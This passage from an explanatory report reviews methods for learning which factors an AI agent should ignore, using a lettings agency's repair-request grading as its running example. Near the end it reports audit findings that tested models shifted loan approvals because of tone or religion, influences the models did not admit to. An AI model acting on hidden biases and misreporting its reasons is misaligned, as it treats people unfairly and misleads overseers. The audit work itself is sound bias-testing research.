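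Managers who think aloud describe what they are paying attention to, and an ignored factor by definition gets little attention. This may be one reason the method would do poorly here, as it did in the reviews. Neither observation nor thinking aloud can establish what should be irrelevant. A manager who skips over the greeting may still have noticed its tone, and an observer cannot tell a habit of favouring one landlord from a policy of doing so.

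Observation can also miss rare exceptions. If the hour is the only sign of a burst pipe in 10 of the agency's 5,000 requests a year, an observer who watches the manager grade 100 of them has about an 18% chance of seeing even one. The observer would probably conclude that the hour never matters. Observation is therefore a good way to find candidate factors, but somebody has to ask separately about scope and tolerance.

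### Imagining what could go wrong

Engineers use negative scenarios, which describe what a system must not do, to find dangers and misuse that a list of desired features would miss. For irrelevance, the interviewer needs two. The first is, "A year from now, you have to apologise to a tenant because of a grade the agent gave. What did it react to that it shouldn't have?" The manager might think of a foreign surname or a complaint about the office, either of which may lead to an irrelevance statement. The second is, "You have to apologise because the agent ignored something. What was it?" This could bring up the newborn baby or the message in the middle of the night, and so expose a false irrelevance statement before anyone tests or trains the agent on it.

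*Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a more systematic version by Doshi and others, adapted from hazard analysis in safety engineering. Developers list the people an agent affects, what those people value and what they could lose. They then identify the behaviour that would cause each loss and write rules against it. For a calendar agent, listing privacy as a value led to a rule against emailing unrelated private information. Developers have not yet tried the process in a study.

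The scenarios yield factors and exceptions to scope. They can also help the manager set a tolerance, since it is easier to say how many apologies a year would be too many than to choose a percentage. But vivid disasters come to mind more easily than dull, repeated unfairness, so the manager may describe a flooded flat in detail and not think of the rude tenants who each wait an extra day.

### Would your choice change?

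Decision analysts, who help people work through complicated choices, test whether a preference depends on something else by asking, "Would your choice between A and B change if C were different?" At the lettings agency, the interviewer might say, "One tenant's boiler has stopped and there is no hot water. Another writes 'water in the kitchen, please come'. Both messages arrive at 2 p.m. Which do you deal with first? Would your answer change if both had arrived at 2 a.m.?" A manager who chooses the boiler by day and the water at night learns that the hour matters, even if they called it irrelevant earlier in the interview.

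A "yes" is therefore very informative. It shows that the factor matters and gives a case in which it does, which helps with the scope. A "no" proves much less. Write *u*(A, *c*) for the urgency of request A when the factor C has the value *c*, and *c*′ for another value of the same factor. The analysts' question tests whether the order of two requests survives the change:

if *u*(A, *c*) > *u*(B, *c*), then *u*(A, *c*′) > *u*(B, *c*′)

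Irrelevance requires something stronger, which is that the change makes no difference to either request:

*u*(A, *c*) = *u*(A, *c*′)

The manager's eight scores illustrate the gap. Politeness added about 1.5 points. A leak with nobody vulnerable in the flat scored 6 when the message was rude and 7 when it was polite, while a vulnerable tenant without a leak scored 3 and 5. The leak ranks higher whether both messages are rude or both are polite, and every other pair in the table also keeps its order. So the manager could truthfully answer "no" to every question about whether politeness would change the order, although it raised every score. If the interviewer took those answers as evidence that politeness was irrelevant, an agent could give a rude tenant a lower score and still appear to comply.

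The interviewer can make the question more sensitive by starting with two requests that the manager considers equally urgent and changing the factor in only one of them: "Suppose the first tenant had been rude. Are they still equal?" Even a small effect would then make one request more urgent than the other. If the two requests are identical apart from the rudeness, the question is a paired example.

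Asking independence questions about every pair of factors takes a lot of time, because twenty factors form 190 pairs and each pair might need several requests. The questions are worth asking about factors the manager has placed under "it depends", and about any "never" where a mistake would be serious. The answers establish scope but not tolerance, because a change in the manager's choice between two requests doesn't show how often the agent may err.

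### What has been tried with agents

Hardly anyone has compared these methods on people who deploy AI agents. Ge and colleagues reviewed 355 papers on building and maintaining agents. Only 26 addressed requirements, the fewest for any stage of development, while 215 addressed testing. They found limited systematic comparison of ways to elicit requirements in the work they reviewed.

The projects they describe mostly show that a procedure can be carried out. Axetorn and others interviewed six employees about what would make them trust a chatbot for personnel matters, and turned the answers into requirements and design decisions. For example, concern about unreliable answers became a requirement to cite sources and to decline to answer when there were none. The researchers did not compare the interviews with another method or measure what the interviews had missed. Another project, closer to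 the question of what should not matter, collected people's judgements of what is necessary and relevant when an assistant fills in a form, and used them to score such assistants. But norms the researchers had identified could override people's answers.

The fit in the table below is therefore a judgement about how each method works, and only the second column reports measurements. By that judgement, an interviewer would begin with the structured interview, use laddering and independence questions on the doubtful factors, and finish with the two negative scenarios.

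| Method | Measured on ordinary requirements | Likely to yield | Fit for irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | Among the most effective for Davis and colleagues; task-based questions gave Rogich and Browne far more detail | Factor, scope, tolerance | Good, if the list includes factors to ignore |
| Laddering | Fuller information than sorting, but harder to apply than an unstructured interview | Scope | Good for factors that matter sometimes |
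| Card sorting | Less effective than interviews | Factor, some scope | Fair, with real requests on the cards |
| Repertory grid | Probably among the scaling techniques, which were harder and less efficient than interviews | Factor | Poor, because it draws out what matters |
| Observation | No pooled result; thinking aloud did worse than interviews | Factor | Fair, but misses rare exceptions |
| Negative scenarios | No pooled result | Factor, exceptions to scope, a basis for tolerance | Good as a check on both kinds of error |
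| Independence questions | No pooled result | Scope | Good for finding relevance; a "no" does not establish irrelevance |

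## Do paired examples work better than questions?

In a paired example, the lettings manager sees two cases that differ in one factor, such as the same message sent at 2 p.m. and at 2 a.m., and only has to say whether both deserve the same grade. This seems easier than stating a general rule, and the pair shows the manager a factor they might not have thought of. Researchers have tried paired examples with robots, online comments and the risk scores of criminal defendants. Most of the experiments date from 2019 to 2023 and used systems far weaker than today's, but their findings about the people who gave the answers are less outdated.

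### Starting from a failure

The most direct test is the 2023 study by Peng and colleagues. Their method begins when a robot fails, for example by crashing on its way to fetch the owner's glass mug.

1. The owner demonstrates the task once, by fetching the mug correctly.
2. The system edits the opening scene, perhaps by making the mug ceramic, and works out what the robot would do in each edited scene. It picks the smallest edit that makes the robot act as the owner did.
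3. The owner sees the failed run next to the successful one and says whether the edited feature should matter.
4. If it shouldn't, the system copies the demonstration, changes only that feature in each copy, and trains the robot further on the copies.

The edited scene is called a counterfactual. To find it, the system minimises

number of edited features, subject to |*a*ₜ(edited) − *a*ₜ(owner)| < ε at every step *t*

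where *a*ₜ(edited) is the robot's action at step *t* in the edited scene, *a*ₜ(owner) is the owner's action, and ε is a small allowance for error. Peng and colleagues simply tried every edit. In VIMA, the largest of their three simulated environments, a robot arm moves objects around a table. With four objects, 29 shapes and 81 colours, there are 432 ways to change one feature and about 79,000 ways to change two, so trying everything soon becomes impractical.

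In a pilot study, five people tried to pick out the features that mattered without seeing any counterfactuals, and none did better than chance. Two selected too many features because they weren't sure how each one would affect the robot, so they missed irrelevances. The other three selected too few, making the error of false irrelevance, which is usually more serious. Given a task like "put it on the blue pan", they selected the target's colour but not its shape, because the target in front of them was a pan and they didn't imagine that it could be anything else.

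The main study had 20 participants aged 18 to 35, 10% of whom had worked with machine learning. Each did 12 tasks, for a total of 240 responses. Participants watched the robot fail, said which feature had caused the failure, and said whether that feature should matter. Then they saw a counterfactual and answered again. In all three environments, they identified the cause significantly more often after seeing the counterfactual. The gain was largest in VIMA, which had the most features to choose from.

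The method itself accounts for part of this gain, because a counterfactual shows the robot succeeding after one feature has changed, which nearly reveals the cause. Some of the gain may also come from answering twice. The procedure has people answer before and after seeing the counterfactual, although the paper describes the comparison as one between different people. The gain is also in identifying what influenced the robot, which is different from knowing what should influence it.

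Peng and colleagues tested the second kind of knowledge by giving participants a wish for which the edited feature mattered, such as going to the blue object. The counterfactual then showed the robot succeeding with an object of another colour, such as red. Participants correctly refused to treat the colour as irrelevant only 79% of the time, even though the instruction named it. Their answers differed significantly between these tasks and tasks in which the colour didn't matter, so they weren't approving everything. But the wishes came from the researchers, so participants had to apply a written instruction rather than work out what they themselves wanted.

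The demonstrations came from an "oracle", a stand-in that always showed the correct behaviour. A real owner might demonstrate clumsily and lead the search to the wrong feature. The fine-tuning results are also partly simulated. The researchers trained robots on the right feature at the rate participants had identified it, and found that more accurate answers led to better performance from the same demonstration.

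At the lettings agency, the AI agent might fail by grading a message about a newborn in an unheated flat "routine". The manager corrects the grade to "emergency". The system then changes the rent, the property code, the tone and the channel one at a time, and finds that the grade becomes "emergency" if the same words arrive by email instead of through the phone app. No interview would have revealed this, because neither the manager nor the designer knew about it. But the manager has to notice a failure first, and the channel has to be on the system's list of things to change.

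*It's Not Just More Demos* (July 2026), a robotics paper, describes a method that doesn't need a failure to start from. The method edits many scenes in advance, checks which edits disturb the actions of an already trained robot, and selects the most disruptive ones for further training. It uses only edits that leave the task unchanged, so someone must first decide what is irrelevant. The paper warns that what counts as irrelevant depends on the task and the robot's situation.

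Pointing out the problem may not be enough to get a useful correction. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), 12 people demonstrated movements to a robot arm without guidance, after watching the robot's own attempt, or after a targeted explanation. In a task about how far the arm should stay from a person, the demonstrations averaged 0.412 without guidance and 0.418 after the explanation, on a scale where higher means farther away. The standard deviation between participants grew from 0.022 to 0.099. A second task, with a laptop, showed a similar but weaker pattern. People apparently took the same explanation to call for different corrections. A yes-or-no question about a pair is less open to differing interpretations, though this study did not try one.

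### Judging pairs of comments

Written comments are closer to repair requests than robot scenes are. *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing* (Dorner, Peychev and colleagues, 2022) studied programs that label online comments as toxic or harmless. Such a program should usually give a comment the same label if it mentions Muslims instead of Christians, or women instead of men. The researchers took real comments and made a second version of each by swapping words using a list, using a model that rewrites text in another style, or asking GPT-3, an early language model, to write it.

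They then showed 720 pairs to crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online. Nine workers judged each pair.

| How the second comment was made | Answers in favour of equal treatment | Pairs with a majority for equal treatment | Answers that nothing else had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word replacement | 85.9% | 97.5% | 88.1% |
| Style model | 85.2% | 96.2% | 79.2% |
| GPT-3 | 83.2% | 93.7% | 78.4% |

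In the last column, about a fifth of the answers for two of the methods reported that the rewriting had changed something besides the group. Today's language models probably make fewer unintended changes, but asking whether anything else changed takes little effort and protects against false alarms later.

Pairs are useful for finding exceptions to a rule. One comment asked whether "you boys" go fishing on vacation. Replacing "you boys" with "you Hindus" can make it read as mockery, and workers often said that pairs like this did not deserve equal treatment. People asked for a rule might say that the group mentioned should never matter. They probably wouldn't think of this exception, but it is easy to see when the two sentences are side by side.

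Dorner and colleagues had 100,000 candidate pairs, far too many for people to judge, so they trained a second program, a filter, to predict whether people would want a pair treated equally. The training data was 5,490 answers collected in six rounds, and each round covered the pairs for which the filter's predictions were least certain. They tested the filter on 500 other pairs. Five people judged each of these pairs, and a majority favored equal treatment for 78.8% of them.

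A filter that approved every pair would be right 78.8% of the time, because that is the share of pairs that deserve equal treatment. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the success rates on the pairs that deserve equal treatment and the pairs that don't (the exceptions), so a filter with no skill scores 50%. The best version scored 66.7%. It recognised 86.8% of the equal pairs but only 46.6% of the exceptions, so it would have passed more than half of the exceptions as false irrelevance statements.

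Single answers were also unreliable. The researchers collected two more answers for each of 500 pairs that one worker and the filter had both labeled "equal", but where the filter's confidence was low. In 47% of these pairs, both new workers contradicted the first. This isn't the general error rate, because the researchers had picked pairs that were likely to be wrong. But the result suggests that the lettings agency could save work by having someone answer again only where a model assigns the first answer low confidence.

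### The training penalty

Dorner and colleagues used the approved pairs to train the program that labels comments. They added a penalty, devised earlier by Garg and others, to the usual training objective:

λ × sum over all pairs of ‖*l*(*s*) − *l*(*s*′)‖

Here *s* and *s*′ are the two comments in a pair, and *l* is the list of raw scores the program computes for the possible labels before it picks the highest. The double bars stand for the distance between the two comments' lists, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

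Suppose the lettings agent gives a polite message scores of 0.2 for emergency, 2.1 for urgent and 1.5 for routine, and gives the rude version 0.2, 1.8 and 1.9, so the grade drops from urgent to routine. The differences are 0, 0.3 and −0.4, so the distance is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. With λ = 5, the value Dorner and colleagues used, the pair adds 2.5 to the total that training is meant to reduce. If the rude version had scored 0.2, 2.4 and 1.1, the penalty would be the same, although both messages would be graded urgent. The penalty therefore discourages harmless differences too. It also doesn't include the manager's tolerance, which has to be applied when someone tests the trained agent.

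Without the penalty, the program gave the same label to both comments in 82.1% of the pairs that people had judged equal. With the penalty, this rose to 96.5% using all the candidate pairs and 97.4% using only those that had passed the filter, a difference small enough to be chance. Filtering made little difference because most of the candidate pairs were already good. With either set of pairs, the program's balanced accuracy at spotting toxic comments fell from 88.2% to 85.9%.

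To test worse pairs, the researchers added 10,000 that matched a toxic comment with an unrelated harmless one. Training on the unfiltered mixture reduced balanced accuracy to 71.1%, with large variation between runs, while filtering kept it at 79.3%. This suggests human judgement is most useful where many of the candidate pairs are wrong. The lettings manager could probably approve a batch of politeness pairs after a quick look, but should check each pair that varies the hour or the tenant's age.

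### Measuring performance instead of asking

People can also supply a standard without giving an opinion. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) wanted to know how much frost, blur or glare a program that recognises cars should be able to handle. They showed about 2,000 crowd workers photographs for a fifth of a second each and asked whether there was a car, not how much frost, blur or glare would be reasonable. Some photographs were originals and others were altered in one of eight ways, and nobody saw the same photograph twice.

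Each altered photograph had a score for visible change, from 0 (none) to 1. The researchers sorted the photographs by this score and looked for the point at which people became significantly less accurate than they were on the originals. For frost, this was 0.84, so up to that score the program must be at least as accurate on frosted photographs as on the originals. A second requirement concerns whether the program's answers stay the same, right or wrong, and its limit for frost is 0.91. Shifts in colour affected people at lower scores, and the limit for both requirements was 0.48.

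Hu and colleagues call this the range that humans tolerate. In an irrelevance statement, it would be part of the scope, because it sets how much frost the statement covers. The tolerance for changes in behaviour is strict. ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, lost only 0.45 percentage points of accuracy under random noise, but it failed because the true loss could plausibly have been as high as 1.45 points. A program passes only if there is enough evidence that it meets the requirement, whereas a tester who looks for proof of a violation passes it when the evidence is inconclusive.

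Pairs can also elicit tolerances in the narrower sense. In *Elicited Adaptation* (Shah, 2026), 60 crowd workers each looked at 200 pairs of similar defendants and judged whether the gap between the two defendants' risk scores was acceptable.

The lettings agency could copy Hu and colleagues' method for spelling. Staff would grade messages with more and more typing errors, and the agency would treat spelling as irrelevant only up to the point where their grading got worse. The agency would need its own measurements, because the limits depend on the material. On a set of smaller, coarser photographs, the accuracy limit for frost was 0.61 instead of 0.84.

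The method would backfire for politeness because it uses human performance as the standard. That is reasonable when the question is whether a car is still visible. But a manager who unintentionally gives polite tenants an extra 1.5 points would start to change grades at the first sign of rudeness, and the method would record that point as the limit of what an agent has to ignore.

### Evidence in favour of rules

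Looking at individual cases does not always produce better answers than writing rules. *Let's Keep It Safe* (Mandel, Best and colleagues, 2019) concerns an educational game that teaches children to draw diagrams of maths problems. An AI system was to choose among about 100 hints written by experts. The researchers needed to know in which of about 540 situations each hint would be safe to show, since a hint written for one diagram can mislead a child who has drawn another.

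Crowd workers using one interface saw a situation and a hint and answered yes or no. Workers using the other saw a hint and built a rule from menus, such as "the hint applies if the larger value is a bracket". The researchers cared most about precision, the share of approvals that were correct, because a wrong approval could mislead a child, while a wrong refusal only withheld a hint. Precision was 41% for rules and 24% for single cases. For about the same total pay, the rules also approved 1,246 combinations of hint and situation, compared with 269 for single cases.

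The result is weaker than it looks. All the rules came from seven workers, so a few careful people could account for the difference. The more demanding task took 22 hours to attract enough workers and the simpler one took about an hour, which suggests that the tasks attracted different kinds of people. The researchers also suspected that automated accounts had done some of the simpler work. Whenever the rule-writers tested a rule, the screen showed examples of situations it included and excluded, so the winning method combined rules with cases. The losing method showed one case at a time, without a second case to compare it with.

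A small change to the simpler task helped more than rules did. When workers had to write an explanation for every "yes" but not for a "no", precision was 87% in one experiment and 73% in another, though each figure is based on 15 or fewer approvals. Extra training did not improve precision. Workers who had to explain both answers approved 32.5% of the cases, while those who had to explain only "yes" approved 10.3%. Some of the second group may have answered "no" to avoid writing an explanation, but a wrong "no" is the safer mistake. An interviewer could similarly ask the lettings manager for a reason whenever they say that two requests deserve the same grade, and accept "different" without one.

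In a more recent study, a direct question easily separated factors that pairs did not. Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, showed 234 people 14 pairs of real defendants each. A model had rated one defendant in each pair low-risk and the other high-risk, and participants said whether that was fair. One group saw only criminal histories. The other three also saw race, sex or age. If people thought age was a good reason to rate two defendants differently, showing it should have led more of them to answer "fair".

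| Factor | "Fair" answers when the factor was shown | People who would let a model use it |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal history only | 54.0% | 91.5% |
| Race | 55.9% | 6.0% |
| Sex | 54.2% | 17.5% |
| Age | 58.5% | 35.5% |

The differences in the middle column are small enough to be due to chance. The last column comes from a single question at the end of the survey, and its values differ widely between factors.

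This counts only partly against paired examples, because most of these were not good ones. In one, the defendants differed in both race and number of convictions, so a participant could call the ratings fair without considering race. The direct question has the opposite weakness, since people know which answer about race is acceptable. The reasons participants chose to write down were more informative than their verdicts. Of 66 comments that mentioned age, 62% used it to justify the different ratings, often by saying that younger people are more likely to offend again. Of 13 that mentioned race, 85% called the ratings unfair and rejected race as a justification.

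### From a pair to a rule

Suppose the manager agrees that a polite and a rude message about a dripping tap deserve the same grade. This could mean that politeness never matters, that it doesn't matter for taps, or that it doesn't matter as long as nobody threatens the staff. The pair fits all three rules, so a person or a program has to decide how broadly to apply the answer.

One approach is to learn a measure of similarity from many judgements. In its simplest form, the distance between two cases *x* and *x*′ is

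*d*(*x*, *x*′)² = sum over all factors *k* of *w*ₖ(*x*ₖ − *x*′ₖ)²

where *x*ₖ is the value of factor *k* in the first case, *x*′ₖ is its value in the second, and *w*ₖ is a weight that the program learns. Cases that are close together should get the same treatment. A weight of zero says that the factor is irrelevant.

Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, tried several methods from this family. Twenty former jurors rated on a five-point scale how likely each of 200 defendants was to commit another crime. The researchers turned the ratings into comparisons, for example by treating two defendants with the same rating as similar. The learned distances predicted new ratings only slightly better than an ordinary unweighted distance, but did clearly better at predicting which of two defendants was more similar to a third.

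Ratings are convenient because many organisations already have them, but a juror who gave two defendants the same score did not say they deserved the same treatment. If race had influenced the scores, the learned weights would reflect it. The simple distance also gives the hour the same weight in every case, so it cannot represent that the hour matters for "water in the kitchen, please come" but not for a loose door handle.

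Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2019), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations*, avoid a fixed formula of this kind. They argue that people can't put a number on how similar two individuals are but can say who deserves equal treatment. Their program recodes each case as a new set of numbers. It keeps cases close together if their data are similar, and also pulls together any two that a judge has paired:

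(1 − γ) × sum of ‖*z*ᵢ − *z*ⱼ‖² over neighbours in the data + γ × sum of ‖*z*ᵢ − *z*ⱼ‖² over judged pairs

The new codes for cases *i* and *j* are *z*ᵢ and *z*ⱼ, and γ sets how much the judgements count relative to the data (the first sum also gives closer neighbours more weight). Once the program has learned the coding, it can code new cases that nobody has judged. In the experiments, the judgements came from a simulated judge, residents' star ratings of their neighbourhoods, and a commercial tool's risk scores, rather than from asking people about pairs.

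A learned similarity also gives the manager nothing to read and correct. The alternative is to follow each pair with a question: "What would have to be different about these two messages for you to grade them differently?" The answer gives a condition in words, and the next pair can test it. Mandel and colleagues' rule-writers did something similar when they looked at examples and adjusted their rules. Mandel and colleagues also suggest using single cases to propose improvements to rules.

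### How many pairs, and who chooses them

With the simulated judge, Lahoti and colleagues came close to the best result using judgements on 600 pairs, or 0.17% of the 360,000 possible pairings of the 600 people in the training data. For the neighbourhoods, the program needed ratings for 30% to 40% of the places to come close to its best result. The simulated judge was a pair of simple statistical models, so its judgements were perfectly consistent, which people's ratings are not.

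The number also depends on how rare the exceptions are. Pairs built from randomly picked requests would probably miss the ten requests a year in which the hour is the only clue, just as an observer would. To have a 95% chance of including even one of them, the agency would need pairs from about 1,500 requests. Covering every combination of conditions would also take many pairs. Five yes-or-no conditions, such as whether there is a leak and whether someone vulnerable lives in the flat, produce 32 situations. Checking 20 factors in each would take 640 pairs, or more than three and a half hours at 20 seconds a pair.

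The choice of pairs matters more than their number. The designer's software can vary each field in the record in turn, which would bring up the agency's old property codes even if nobody knew they were meaningless. It is less likely to include the vague 2 a.m. message. To cover cases like that, the interviewer can ask the manager for the most misleading requests they remember and build pairs around them.

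Varying the pairs also helps. Dorner and colleagues trained one program on pairs made by swapping among 50 words for social groups. It treated 98.3% of such pairs equally, but only 86.3% of the pairs from the style model. A program trained on the style model's pairs treated about 95% of both kinds equally. An agent trained on pairs that differ only in the word "please" may likewise still react to sarcasm.

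### Who gave the answers

None of these experiments asked deployers about an agent they were going to use. Peng and colleagues recruited participants at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and told them what to want. Dorner and colleagues, Hu and colleagues, and Mandel and colleagues all used crowd workers. Wang and colleagues used former jurors, who had relevant experience but no stake in the defendants' cases. The residents in Lahoti and colleagues' data knew their neighbourhoods but had only left reviews of them.

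Deployers might well do better. Dorner and colleagues expect experts and people with a stake in the outcome to disagree less than their crowd workers did, and they recommend collecting their judgements for any serious use. A lettings manager would also know things a stranger couldn't, such as which tenants work nights. But the manager has an agency to run and may not have time for a long exercise. The former jurors, who were paid, took 71 minutes on average to get through 200 defendants.

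## Can a language model do the asking?

A small lettings agency is unlikely to hire a requirements engineer to set up one agent, and its manager won't sit through hundreds of pairs. A language model could take over part of the work by interviewing the manager, proposing factors for the agent to ignore, or helping to test the agent so that the manager answers questions only about the factors that sway the agent.

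### Holding the interview

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of the idea. GPT-4 questioned people for five minutes about which online articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or what a valid email address looks like. Depending on the group, GPT-4 asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions or made up borderline cases for people to judge. Other participants wrote a short paragraph about their preferences. Everyone then judged new cases, and GPT-4 tried to predict those judgements from what each person had told it.

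The study had 388 participants. GPT-4's questions led to better predictions than the written paragraphs in 6 of 10 comparisons, or 7 of 10 when the score also rewarded speed. Yes-or-no questions beat the paragraphs on all three subjects, though for the stolen bread the difference could be due to chance. For email addresses, predictions based on the paragraphs were slightly worse than predictions made with no information. One person wrote that an address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. A lettings manager who writes the agent's instructions alone could make the same kind of mistake.

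In *LLMREI*, Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang (2025) had a chatbot based on GPT-4o conduct 33 full requirements interviews with students who played the owner of a hair salon or a ski resort. The chatbot made about as many common interviewing mistakes as trained students had made in 18 earlier interviews. With the better of two sets of instructions, it fully elicited 60.94% of the requirements and partly elicited another 12.76%. The researchers gave no such figure for the human interviewers. When participants showed impatience, the chatbot ended the interview quickly and sometimes skipped its closing questions.

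The participants had just read a description of what the owner wanted, so the chatbot only had to get them to repeat it. Tacit knowledge is harder to reach. *ReqElicitGym* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 website projects. A language model played the client and was meant to reveal a hidden requirement only when a question addressed it. The best of seven interviewing models, DeepSeek V3.2, uncovered 32% of the hidden requirements. GPT-5.2 uncovered 13%, although it nearly always used all 20 turns. Newer models may do better, but asking more questions doesn't help if they are the wrong ones. The models found almost no requirements about visual style, a matter of taste that a client may not think to mention.

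*From Chat to Interview* (2026) studies one remedy, giving the model interviewing experience in a structured form. A simpler remedy for finding out which factors should not matter is to give the model the designer's list of factors. It can then ask every deployer the same questions about each factor, without tiring or skipping questions that sound silly.

A model can also support a human interviewer. In *AI-assisted Script Management for Requirements Elicitation Interviews*, Singhal, Carvalho and Breaux (2026) compared 21 untrained interviewers who had a model's help with 22 who had an hour's training and no help. The model wrote the script, tracked which topics had come up and suggested follow-up questions on request.

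| Average per interview | With the model's help | With training only |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the script, out of 100 | 92.8 | 74.8 |
| Scripted questions covered | 86% | 69% |
| Topics covered | 9.6 | 14.5 |
| Follow-up questions per topic | 3.43 | 1.15 |

The difference in script quality is less impressive than it looks, because the marking scheme closely matched the rules in the model's instructions. A single rule, which required at least five topics and more than one question per topic, accounted for 8.3 of the 18 points. The study also can't separate the effect of the model from that of training. Still, the assisted interviewers asked more about fewer topics, probably because their scripts had only half as many. Asking more about a topic would help a manager work out when a tenant's age matters, but the phone app would not come up if the script left it out.

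### Proposing what to ignore

A model can suggest factors instead of waiting for the manager to name them. Habib, Graziotin and Wagner (2025), in *ReqBrain*, distinguish elicitation from generation, in which a model writes requirements that no one has yet confirmed. *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations* (2026) describes a system that infers unstated needs from interview transcripts. Experts saw useful potential in 75% of those needs on average. But if a model proposed 40 irrelevance statements and a quarter were false, the manager would have to catch ten errors.

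Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, have a model decide what is irrelevant and build its decision directly into training. IRL stands for inverse reinforcement learning, in which a robot watches demonstrations and infers a reward, meaning a score for how good each situation is. One demonstration fits many rewards. If someone guides a robot arm around a laptop while it carries a mug, they may want to protect the laptop, or they may want the mug close to the person on the other side. The method uses a spoken or written instruction to narrow this down:

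1. If the instruction is vague, such as "Stay away", a language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path and works out what the person wanted to avoid.
2. A language model reads the clarified instruction and marks each of the 19 numbers that describe the scene as relevant (1) or irrelevant (0). For "Stay away from the laptop", it should mark only the positions of the laptop and the robot's hand as relevant.
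3. During training, the system randomly changes each irrelevant number and penalises the reward if it changes too.
4. The robot takes the path with the highest total reward.

The penalty is

average over demonstrations of the sum, over all *s* and *j*, of (1 − *m*ⱼ) × |*r*(*s*⁽ʲ⁾) − *r*(*s*)|

Here *s* is the scene at one moment, *s*⁽ʲ⁾ is the same scene with number *j* changed, *r* is the learned reward given the instruction, and *m*ⱼ is the mark. A relevant number has *m*ⱼ = 1, so the term is zero and the reward is free to depend on it. Training minimises

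misfit to the demonstrations + λ × penalty

where λ sets the weight of the penalty.

Penalizing the use of numbers marked irrelevant leaves room to correct the model's mistakes, unlike the more obvious method of setting those numbers to zero. If the model wrongly marks the laptop's position as irrelevant, setting it to zero removes it for good, however many demonstrations are given. With a penalty, the reward can still use the position. If the demonstrations keep curving around the laptop, a reward that ignores it fits them badly, and training may produce one that uses the position despite the penalty.

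The simulated results support this. When a language model supplied the marks, deletion did poorly, especially as the number of demonstrations grew, but the penalty still worked well. A method that used the instruction only as an extra input needed on average 4.7 times as many demonstrations to match the penalty. Hwang and colleagues also ran tests on a real robot arm, using 1,200 demonstrations from two experts. There, the penalty method, again with a language model's marks, chose paths that fell short of the best available path by 44.8% less than those of the instruction-only method.

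In tests with one preference at a time, the model marked every relevant number as relevant when given clear instructions, but about a fifth of the numbers it marked as relevant were irrelevant. With vague instructions, it also made the more serious error of marking relevant numbers as irrelevant, which it did for 9% of them. Clarifying the instructions first made it much less likely to mark irrelevant numbers as relevant, but it still marked 12% of the relevant numbers as irrelevant. The difference between 9% and 12% could be due to chance.

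The method would be less reliable at the lettings agency. "Stay away from the laptop" names what matters, but "grade repairs by urgency" doesn't name any field in the tenant's record. The model would have to guess, and it might well mark the time a message was sent as irrelevant. Past grades could correct that mistake only if they included enough vague messages sent at night. The penalty could also be too lenient. If rent predicts the agency's past grades, the trained system may still use it despite the penalty, even though the manager wants it ignored. A lenient penalty is safer when the model is guessing, but once the manager has confirmed that a field should be ignored, the designer can raise λ or delete the field.

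### Testing the agent first

The designer can also find out what sways the agent before anyone questions the manager. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automated this for hiring, loans and university admissions. A language model reads 30 sample applications and suggests factors that might affect a decision. For each factor, it writes two versions of many applications, one with the factor strengthened and one with it removed. Another model discards any factor whose rewrites also changed something else, which removed 42% of the suggested factors. The system then runs the remaining pairs through the model under test and counts the decisions that flip in each direction.

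Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models. Gemma 3 27B approved 4.4 percentage points more loan applications when the tone was formal and 4.8 points more when the applicant seemed proficient in English. Claude Sonnet 4 approved 3.7 points more when the applicant belonged to a minority religion. The researchers leave it to the user to decide which of these effects are wrong, so their results amount to a list of questions for a deployer.

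A lettings agency would need to change one step. The researchers wanted influences that models don't admit to, so they dropped factors that a model often gave as a reason for its decision. The agency would need to keep those factors, because an agent that openly writes "the tenant is rude, so this can wait" is still breaking the manager's rule.

### Few questions, and concrete ones

Even with a short list, the form of the question matters. A busy manager may approve "the hour is irrelevant unless the message is insufficiently specific" without much thought. *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, ECOOP 2026) argues that demands on people should be "meaningful" and "moderate". People should judge things they can understand, because otherwise haste and trust in the machine lead them to approve without really checking.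 They should also make few judgements, each of which settles a lot, because they tire and make mistakes.

Their tool, PICK, uses a language model to turn a description in ordinary language into several candidate rules, usually about four. The tool then looks for concrete cases on which the candidates disagree and shows them to the user two at a time. The user accepts or rejects each case, or says they are unsure. The tool drops a candidate after it contradicts the user twice, so one slip doesn't decide the outcome. The remaining candidate must also have allowed at least one case that the user accepted, so it can't be chosen merely because the others were eliminated. If no candidate remains, the user has to restate what they want.

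The researchers tested PICK on three kinds of rule. The kind most like an irrelevance statement with a scope was a policy about who may read or change which documents. On three problems, with 50 people in each group, crowd workers who chose directly from a list of written policies were right 40% to 46% of the time. Those who judged cases without seeing the policies were right 64% to 70% of the time, though the difference was statistically clear on only one problem.

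On formulas about sequences of events, novices who used PICK were right 56% of the time, compared with 43% and 44% for trained people in two earlier studies. But the trained people had to write the formulas, which is harder than choosing between them. Novices who reached the right formula typically made 8 to 16 judgements per problem. At that rate, 20 factors would take at least 160 judgements, so it makes sense to find out first which factors sway the agent.

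### A conversation about repair requests

Suppose the designer's software changes 20 factors, one at a time, in 2,000 past repair requests. When the software submits the same requests twice without changes, 8% of the grades differ. The last column subtracts this 8%.

| Factor changed | Grades that changed | Effect of the factor |
|---|---|---|
| Tone, from polite to rude | 15% | 7 points |
| Channel, from email to phone app | 14% | 6 points |
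| Hour, from 2 p.m. to 2 a.m. | 12% | 4 points |
| Property code, from old to new | 11% | 3 points |
| Rent, from low to high | 9% | 1 point |
| Spelling, surname and 13 others | About 8% | About 0 |

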